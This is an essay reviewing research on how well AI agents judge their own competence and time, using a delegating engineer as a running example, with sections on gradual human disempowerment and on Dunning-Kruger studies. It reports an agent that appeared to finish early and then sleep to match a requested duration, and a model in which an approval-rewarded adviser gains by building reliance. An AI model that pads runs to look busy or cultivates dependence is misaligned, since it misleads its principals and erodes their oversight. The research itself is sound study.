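Even if an AI were honest, skilled and perfectly calibrated, there would still be a reason not to let its judgement of its own competence decide how much work it gets. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. "Rentier states", which depend on income such as oil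 revenue, have less reason to do so. If AI systems did most of the work, governments might come to resemble rentier states.

A firm hands a task to an AI because the AI does it better, or because its competitors have already done so. Many such steps could add up to a loss of influence that people can't reverse, even if no AI seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could happen even while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals.

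Their argument about delegation in general exposes a gap in any self-assessment. An AI may judge correctly a thousand times in a row that it can do a repair, without ever assessing whether the engineer will still be able to take the work back. The break-even formula, (V + L)/(G + L), shows how her loss of skill can justify further delegation. In the earlier example, with G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold of 0.90 ruled out an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. But V, the value of not delegating, falls as she gets out of practice. At V = 0 the threshold is 0.80. At V = −5, when she is more likely to make the fault worse than to mend it, the threshold is 0.70, and the same agent qualifies without having improved. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop in government, where each decision that bypasses people weakens their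 capacity to judge the next one.

The engineer may not notice how much control she has given up, because she still approves every handover. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the engineer approves every task the agent rates above 0.90, she has formal authority, but the agent's estimates determine what it gets to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people tend to stop scrutinising such decisions, and proposes adding some friction to the approval step.

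Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of growing reliance. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts at zero follows 60% of the advice after ten rounds and levels off at 83%. An adviser that earns a reward for approval in each round can gain by building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy includes no such effort in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. A test of short sessions could therefore miss the problem entirely.

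The natural reply is to take only steps that can be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting it back, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. The engineer can give each standing permission an expiry date and keep doing some repairs herself. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a delegated repair is worth 7.5 to her and one she keeps is worth 5. Keeping 20 repairs out of 100 therefore lowers the total value from 750 to 700, or by about 7%, which may be worth accepting to stay able to do the work. She would have to start early, though. In Oberman's model, capping the adviser's influence limits further loss, and resetting its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither restores what the person has already lost.

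It is much less certain that a whole society would slide this way. Kulveit and colleagues argue from historical comparisons and incentives, and they don't estimate how likely it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they model only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition and conflict that such changes usually provoke. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, since some people would surely resist, as others have resisted new technologies before. But opposition helps only if it comes while people can still do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power could by then be shaping both policy and public opinion in favour of more automation.

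They also expect rules that limit AI's authority to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome such rules are, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The engineer can decide to keep doing a fifth of her repairs herself, but her firm may not let her if its competitors delegate all of theirs and charge less.

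## The case that AI systems understate what they can do

An engineer can also lose time by delegating too little. If an agent predicts that it will probably fail at a repair it would have completed, an engineer who believes the prediction spends an afternoon on work she could have handed over. People who think AI systems often understate their abilities expect this to happen regularly, and an engineer who guards only against overconfidence won't notice it.

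### What a needless refusal costs

In the earlier example, a success is worth 10, a failure loses 40 and keeping the task is worth 5, so delegating breaks even at a 90% chance of success. If the agent succeeds at 95% of repairs of some kind but estimates its chance at 85%, the engineer keeps the work and gets 5 per repair, when delegating would have been worth 7.5 on average.

She can lose far more when an agent overstates its ability than when it understates it. She loses at most 5 by keeping a task, if the agent was certain to succeed, and at most 45 by delegating one, if it was certain to fail. But when a failure loses only 1, those maximums are 5 and 6, and she has almost as much reason to worry about understatement as about overstatement. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2025 said they mostly delegated tasks that were low-stakes or easy to check, so tasks where a failure loses little are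 common.

Understatement is also harder to detect than overconfidence, because an overconfident agent's failures are recorded, while nothing shows how the agent would have done on the tasks the engineer keeps. She can test its low estimates by delegating a few tasks that it rates just below her threshold. On average, she loses 2.5 per trial if the agent's estimate of 85% is right and gains 2.5 if the true rate is 95%. Twenty trials would produce about three failures in the first case and one in the second. That difference isn't reliable, because an agent with an 85% success rate would fail at most once about 18% of the time. She could run more trials on a copy of the service, where a failed patch does no damage.

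### Why a model might underrate itself

Text about AI goes out of date quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

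A language model is in a worse position than a human forecaster, because its training text mostly predates it and so can't include its performance. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If the newest models described in any detail in the training text are a year older than the model trained on it, a model that bases its estimate of its own time horizon on theirs will be too low by a factor of almost four.

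A model may still understate its abilities after succeeding at many tasks in training. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training adjusts its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. This improves the model's skill but doesn't necessarily leave a record of which tasks it solved or how often. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, suggests that models have no memory of what this training could have taught them about themselves, and that their self-image may come more from descriptions of earlier models than from their own behaviour.

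Developers also train assistants in how to talk about themselves. If the training rewards a cautious tone, a model can learn to say "as an AI, I may make mistakes" whether or not it is likely to make one. Out-of-date text about AI could make a model underrate itself even without this training, so to measure the training's effect, researchers would have to compare the same model's self-descriptions before and after it was trained as an assistant.

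### What models say about their own level

Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to guess which model they were, and let them give several guesses with a weight on each. The models got no system prompt, the instructions that a developer normally places before a conversation. They named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but couldn't identify their version or whether they were one of the family's larger or smaller models. In an ordinary chat the system prompt contains this information, so the set-up partly explains the result.

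The results on ability matter more to a principal. Variengien had models estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a model in the company's lowest tier.

These are quick experiments, and an index score is an odd thing to ask a model for. A strong chess player who has never entered a tournament could badly misjudge what her official rating would be without misjudging any particular position. But modesty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable and Haiku gave similar answers. If every model subtracted the same amount from its true score, the stronger one would still report a higher score. An engineer who used such answers to choose between the two would have no reason to prefer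 Fable, and an agent that divides its work among other models would have the same problem.

Variengien gave the models web access and the ability to run code so that they could measure their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released after that date. This inference is sensible, but it relies on release dates rather than evidence of what the model can do. Testing may have helped little because solving a problem doesn't show how many other models could have solved it, and a model needs that comparison to place itself on the index.

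A model's low rating of itself on benchmarks may also be closer to the truth about its ability at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. If Fable had reported its index score accurately, a principal might have expected too much of it on such work.

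### Estimates of time

An engineer with a deadline may also ask the agent how long a repair will take. If its estimate is three weeks but it would finish in a day, she may give the repair to somebody else or drop it.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the work. The tasks included writing, debugging and reasoning, and took between 1 and 90 seconds.

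| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on 11 misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 |

The two commercial models greatly overestimated the time they needed. The two small open models tended to underestimate it, and their estimates had no clear relation to the real durations.

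In the misleading pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, a coding task labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 misidentified the slower task in nine of 11 pairs, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that it judges time by how difficult a task looks. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A model guessing at random would do this badly about 3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of four such models would do so is about one in eight.

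The models estimated how long a task had taken no more accurately after finishing it than before. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On longer jobs with tools it underestimated instead, giving "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents much newer than GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The agents had access to a clock but still mostly overestimated how long the tasks would take them, whereas people usually underestimate when they plan. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a blog post on the same set of tasks, reports that Claude Fable overestimated by a factor of three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of seven. The error was worst on short tasks and disappeared only on tasks that took several hours.

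The post also describes a test in which agents had to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. They tended to predict that the work would take about 90 minutes. An agent that always gave that estimate would predict nine times the actual time for a ten-minute job, the right time for a 90-minute job, and half the actual time for a three-hour job. Much of agents' apparent underestimation of their speed could therefore come from giving a stock estimate for tasks that happen to be short.

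*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports another result that counts against modesty as the explanation. When the researchers varied the prompts, both models estimated that they work slightly faster than other leading AI agents and four times as fast as a human expert. Modesty alone would hardly lead a model to rank itself above its peers. The models seem to be wrong about how fast AI agents work in general, as they would be if their training text were out of date.

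Agents estimate how long a run took more accurately when they have outside evidence of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long finished runs had taken, then removed the time cues from the transcripts and asked again. The typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. When told to work for a set period, Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Fable. But in 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish early and then slept, so good timekeeping didn't always mean more work on the task.

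Even the direction of the error depends on what the agent has to estimate. A reply to a critic in the comments under *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* mentions BAGEN, which tested whether agents can predict the resources they still need and came to the opposite conclusion about budgets.

### Too modest in general, too confident on the task

These findings are consistent with the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. A model can underrate what systems like it can do in general and still overrate its chance of fixing a particular bug, because it bases the two judgments on different information. When asked about its general abilities, it may rely on what people have written about AI. For a particular bug, it has an error report and some code to work from, and it may find a plausible solution without noticing the flaws in the fix.

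An engineer can check for this mismatch before any repair begins. Suppose she shows the agent a list of 100 bugs and asks how many it will fix, and it says 50. She then asks for its chance of fixing each bug, and the answers average 90%. These chances add up to 90 expected fixes, so at least one of its estimates must be wrong, though she needs results to find out which. If the agent fixes 70, its estimate of the total was 20 too low and its estimates for single bugs were 20 percentage points too high on average.

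She would therefore need a separate correction for each kind of question. If she had read that AI systems are too modest and raised the 90% figures, she would have made them less accurate. When an agent rates its general abilities low, she has a reason to try it on tasks she had ruled out, but not to raise its estimate for the current repair.

### Whether modest wording carries information

Modest wording is informative only if the agent uses it more often before failures than before successes. Suppose an agent fixes 70% of bugs, and warns that it may be wrong before 90% of its failures and 90% of its successes. The engineer learns nothing from the warning, because the chance of success is 70% with or without it.

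Now suppose it gives the warning before 90% of its failures but only 30% of its successes. Out of 100 bugs, it warns about 27 of the 30 it fails to fix and 21 of the 70 it fixes, so its success rate after a warning is 21/48, or 44%. It gives no warning on the other 52 and fixes 49 of them, or 94%. With a threshold of 0.90, she should delegate the bugs that come without a warning and keep the rest. The warning may come purely from habit, but she can still use it if its frequency varies with the task.

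General modesty looks more like the uninformative case, because Fable's and Haiku's self-ratings differed so little. Trained denials can also interfere with research on what models know about themselves. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. The review examines how accurate answers relate to denials of having mental states, which come from the model's identity as an AI, and finds the overall results "fairly messy". A denial in such a test may be a learned phrase rather than a report, but the model wouldn't necessarily report accurately without it.

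Giving the agent a real option to hand bugs back, as in Ackerman's experiments, would help the engineer tell whether its doubts are informative. They are if it would have failed on most of the bugs it returns, which she can check by having it attempt some of them anyway. If it warns on every bug that it may fail but still attempts them all, she can ignore the warnings.

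## Whether models can tell in advance which tasks they will fail

The three views about self-assessment make different predictions about how an agent will estimate its chance of completing particular tasks. If asking an agent about its own competence is worthwhile, its estimates should be higher for tasks it will complete than for tasks it will fail. If agents overlook their own gaps, their estimates should be too high, and about as high for failures as for successes. If they underrate themselves, their estimates should be too low.

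### Estimates for short programs

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked models from three families (Llama, GPT and Claude) how likely they were to solve each task in a single attempt, and warned them that a failure after a confident prediction would have very bad consequences. Separately, they had the models attempt the tasks.

All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend in either measure. But the Claude improvement began from a low level, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. The most capable model in the study was not necessarily the best judge of its own chances. The newest models tested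 were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

### Whether models learn from failure

In a second experiment, a model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted, and it was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

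The researchers chose the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models tested at the time had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average. A model that judged perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

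The models differed widely in how much they learned. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model became fully realistic, and even on the ninth contract they all estimated their chance of success at above 50% on average.

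Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, since its AUROC did not improve. Suppose a model rates solvable contracts a little higher than unsolvable ones but accepts them all, so it gains nothing from its ranking. If it becomes more selective and accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns (0.65 − 0.35)/2, or 15 cents per contract, with the same ranking. Greater caution is therefore enough to raise profits in this game, provided the model has some ability to rank contracts.

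The contracts were also easier to sort than real work would be, because each was a task that either all the models or none of them could do. A model could therefore do well by recognising problems that are hard in general, without being able to judge its own particular abilities.

### Bad estimates or bad decisions?

A model might lose money because it misjudges its chances of success, or because it judges them well but then chooses badly. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues compared each model's decisions with the probabilities it had stated. The models closely followed a cut-off, accepting contracts when their stated probability of success was above it and declining the rest. The cut-off could depend on how much the model had earned so far.

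At the cut-off, a rational decision-maker is indifferent between accepting and declining. If w is its profit so far, u(w) is how much it values that profit and p is the cut-off, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

A model that cared only about average profit would accept every contract that it rated above 50%. Suppose instead that a model with no profit yet accepts only contracts that it rates above 70%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 = −2.3, so losing a dollar matters to it 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse in this way, and every model preferred more money to less. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but they did badly because the estimates were too high.

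This result is some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect the models' actual estimates, because they predict the models' decisions. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked for the probability and the decision separately. Each model gave both in the same reply, probability first, so it may have picked whichever decision fitted the number it had just written.

### Estimates before, during and after a repair

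The authentication fault is more like the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that an agent has to fix over many steps. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models up to 70 tool calls per fault, such as commands to read or edit a file. After each call, the model estimated its chance of success. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the fault.

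The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each fault, but for most models they didn't. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the faults they went on to fix, which at first improved their ranking, but their confidence on the faults they failed to fix slowly caught up. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked faults significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the rest, and sometimes worse.

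Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to about four files and 107 lines on average. Before the repair, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, and in one version of this review the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

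| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

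All three models were far too confident at every stage in the table. The evidence that they could rank the tasks is much weaker than in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment. Only one of the seven intervals, for Claude after a bug search, lies wholly above 0.50, so most of these results are compatible with guessing. A test with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes is too small to distinguish a weak ability to rank from none.

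The models ranked tasks slightly better before the repair than after an ordinary review, although they had less information. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they went in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

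The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about as much on successes as on failures, so a drop in confidence is not a good reason to stop a run. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on tasks it completed (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Gemini did somewhat better, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last of these checks.

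In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude models became more confident as they worked. The set-up differed from Kaddour and colleagues' in several ways that could explain this. In particular, Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to inspect an unfinished attempt.

### What the overestimate costs

Suppose the engineer earns $1 for each working patch and loses $1 for each failure, as in the contract game. If she believes GPT's average estimate of 73%, she expects to make $0.73 − $0.27 = $0.46 per task. At the true success rate of 35%, she loses $0.65 − $0.35 = $0.30 per task on average.

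She could correct GPT's estimates using its track record. Kaddour and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. With the corrected estimates she would avoid losing money, but they would give her little help in choosing tasks, because with an AUROC of 0.58, GPT succeeds only slightly more often on the tasks it rates highly than on the rest.

To see why, suppose GPT rates half of the 100 tasks "high" and half "low". With 35 successes in total, an AUROC of about 0.58 means the high group contains 21 successes and 29 failures, and the low group contains 14 successes and 36 failures. The corrected estimates are 42% for the high group and 28% for the low group. Both are perfectly calibrated but below the break-even probability of 50%, so she keeps all 100 tasks, just as she would have if she had known only the base rate of 35%.

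The ranking would be useful if her break-even probability were between 28% and 42%. For example, if a success earned $2 and a failure still cost $1, she would break even at 33%. Delegating only the high group would then earn her 21 × $2 − 29 × $1 = $13, compared with $5 for delegating everything. For many repairs, though, a failure costs more than a success earns, so the break-even probability is above 50%.

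### Looking for bugs and asking other models

The bug-finding prompt made all three models less overconfident, but it did not clearly help them tell working patches from failed ones. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones. Subtracting a constant would have had the same effect, and Platt scaling did better. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found real faults. However, the difference between working and failed patches was not statistically significant for either model.

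Telling a reviewer to look for bugs can improve its estimate. In one example, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier, and it added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, which is cheap if it prevents even an occasional expensive mistake.

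Agreement among models from different companies was a poor guide to whether the engineer should delegate a task. In estimates made before the repair, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed (taking 50% as the dividing line) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all of these agreements must have been predictions of success. Models that predict success on almost every task will usually agree, even if their estimates are uninformative. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 65% to 78% of the tasks, depending on the model. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

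The researchers also checked on 25 patches whether models favour their own work. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches may simply have been better, since it completed more of the tasks. Every combination of rater and author was overconfident, so favouritism can't be the main reason for the inflated estimates.

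### Knowing what is hard for oneself

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to rank questions by how hard they would find them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in groups of four, along with the answers. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, when two results were the same, if the model used more tokens to answer it. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to reason at length averaged 68.3%, and comparable models without this training averaged 68.7%.

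These scores mostly measure whether models could predict the length of their own answers, rather than whether they could foresee failure. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly. If their errors fell at random, both answers would have been right or both wrong in about four-fifths of the pairs, and the order within those pairs would have depended on how many tokens the model used.

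In a smaller experiment in the same study, Ezra and colleagues asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model chose the capital of France and explained that it might say Berlin. Larger models chose more obscure facts, such as the exact value of the gravitational constant, but nearly all the models then answered their own question correctly. The models also had to predict whether they would refuse various requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, and most models erred mainly by expecting to refuse requests that they then answered.

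Recognising what is hard for any model may be enough for choosing which bugs to delegate, but it helps less in judging whether a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these abilities separately in small Qwen2.5 agents playing a text-based game of household tasks. The agents' confidence in the first few steps predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.83 across different tasks, but only 0.46 to 0.61, close to guessing, across repeated attempts at the same task.

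### Evidence from newer models

Barkan and colleagues presented their study at ICLR in 2026. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the contract experiment, or of Kaddour and colleagues' comparison of estimates before, during and after a repair, on models released since the middle of the year. Several newer studies address some of the same questions.

Suvarna and colleagues' study of command-line tasks is the closest to Barkan and colleagues' first experiment. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21. Predicting the model's true success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.20, slightly better than the model's own uncorrected estimates. The study does not report AUROC, so it is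 unclear how well the models ranked the tasks.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis. The model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, gave a probability for each, and then spent almost three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, 87 remained. The model had predicted a 62% success rate on these, or about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10%), and a computer checked each proof.

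The model's AUROC was 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the ones it rated highest. But with only nine successes, the margin of error on the AUROC is roughly ±0.2, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems were closely related.

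The 51-point gap probably exaggerates how overconfident the model is about conjectures in general. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those with high estimates, which favors problems it overestimated. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, adds to whatever general bias the model has. A principal who lets an agent pick its own work should expect the same effect.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on robot control. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, directed a simulated person through 100 household tasks. Before starting each task, the models predicted which of its requirements they would meet and how likely this prediction was to be exactly right. The AUROC of these estimates ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna. The models were still overconfident, with calibration errors between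 0.14 and 0.55. Unlike the agents in the two earlier studies, all eight predicted the outcome more accurately after finishing a task than before starting it.

These rankings are much better than those Kaddour and colleagues found, but the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer models. The household tasks ranged from waving to jobs with several goals that the model had to complete in order. A forecaster that knew only that waving is easier would rank many pairs correctly. The SWE-bench Pro repairs were all difficult, so fewer pairs were easy to rank. The engineer's agent may rank her bugs well if they range from typing errors to redesigns, but it will probably do worse if she has already fixed the easy ones herself.

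Agents' own estimates also miss some failures that can be predicted in other ways. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares the confidence that four models stated after tasks in simulated phone apps with estimates based on how similar past tasks turned out. The stated confidence scored 0.72 on average, and the estimates from past results scored 0.86.

### Why the error depends on difficulty

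Put side by side, the in-advance estimates vary much less than the results.

| Tasks | Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Harder command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| SWE-bench Pro repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 51 points |

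The success rates span 63 points, but the estimates span only 24. The table can't establish a general rule, because the models differ from row to row and the conjectures needed an estimate of at least 50% to make the list. But Suvarna and colleagues saw the same pattern within one study. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a research survey, likewise describes smaller models as overconfident in general and larger ones as overconfident mainly on difficult tasks.

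One explanation is that models start with a fairly high estimate and adjust it too little for each task. If so, they should underestimate themselves on tasks they nearly always complete. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something like this when they asked agents to score their own work after rebuilding a program. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5, whose programs passed about 97% of the tests on average, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one program that both models got badly wrong, each estimated its score at about 70%, while the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

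People who disagree about whether AI systems overstate or understate their abilities may therefore be looking at different tasks. This makes it risky for the engineer to apply a correction from easy bugs to hard ones. If she learned to subtract 13 percentage points on easy tasks and did the same for repairs like those in SWE-bench Pro, she would lower an estimate of 70% to 57%. With a break-even probability of 50%, she would still delegate work that succeeds only 35% of the time.

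## What research on human self-assessment predicts for AI

As tasks get harder, people's estimates of their own performance fall less than their results do. Psychologists reported this in the 1970s and have since compared self-ratings with results in thousands of studies. This research suggests where an AI agent's estimates of its own performance are likely to be wrong, although psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the most famous experiments.

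### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people who lack a skill also overlook the mistakes this causes, and tested the idea in four studies of Cornell undergraduates. The students took a test and then estimated their percentile among their classmates, where 50 is average. In three of the studies they also estimated how many questions they had got right. For the humour test, students rated 30 jokes and scored well if their ratings matched those of professional comedians.

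The table shows the results for the students who scored in the bottom quarter.

| Test | Students in study | Actual percentile | Own estimate of ability | Correct answers | Own estimate of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12th | 68th | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

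Students in the top quarter placed themselves too low. In grammar, for example, they scored in the 89th percentile but put their ability in the 72nd. They estimated their raw test scores almost correctly, so Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had overrated their classmates. After grading five classmates' tests, the top students raised their self-ratings. Students in the bottom quarter graded the same tests less accurately and did not lower theirs.

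In the card-puzzle study, half the students then got a short lesson in the logic behind the puzzles. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. Those who had taken it also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Students in the top quarter raised their estimates after the lesson, so it didn't simply make students pessimistic.

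### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Most of the pattern in the table could arise even if weak and strong students judged themselves equally well. Suppose every student starts by assuming she is at the 65th percentile and gets only a faint idea of how the test went, so she raises or lowers her estimate by only 0.3 points for each point her true percentile is above or below 50. A student at the 13th percentile then puts herself at the 54th, and one at the 90th puts herself at the 77th. These estimates are close to those in the card-puzzle study, where the bottom and top quarters scored at the 13th and 90th percentiles and put their ability at the 55th and 76th.

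This explanation combines regression to the mean with people's general belief that they are better than average. Regression to the mean occurs because estimates that only loosely follow the scores are less extreme than the scores. An article in The Psychologist describes a related objection by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, that a typical study uses the same score to identify weak performers and to measure their error. A student who knows her grammar but has a bad day on the test then counts as both unskilled and overconfident.

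Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that regression to the mean wouldn't produce. If less able people have less insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered, and the line relating ability to self-rating should bend. Neither pattern appeared among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that they converted the self-ratings to IQ points on an unsuitable scale.

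Regression can't explain why a lesson changed the weak students' estimates, but that was one small experiment. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies online, with about 3,500 people in each, and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both models, people combine a prior belief about their ability with their impression of how each question went. One model assumes that everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer was right, and the other lets this ability vary with the score.

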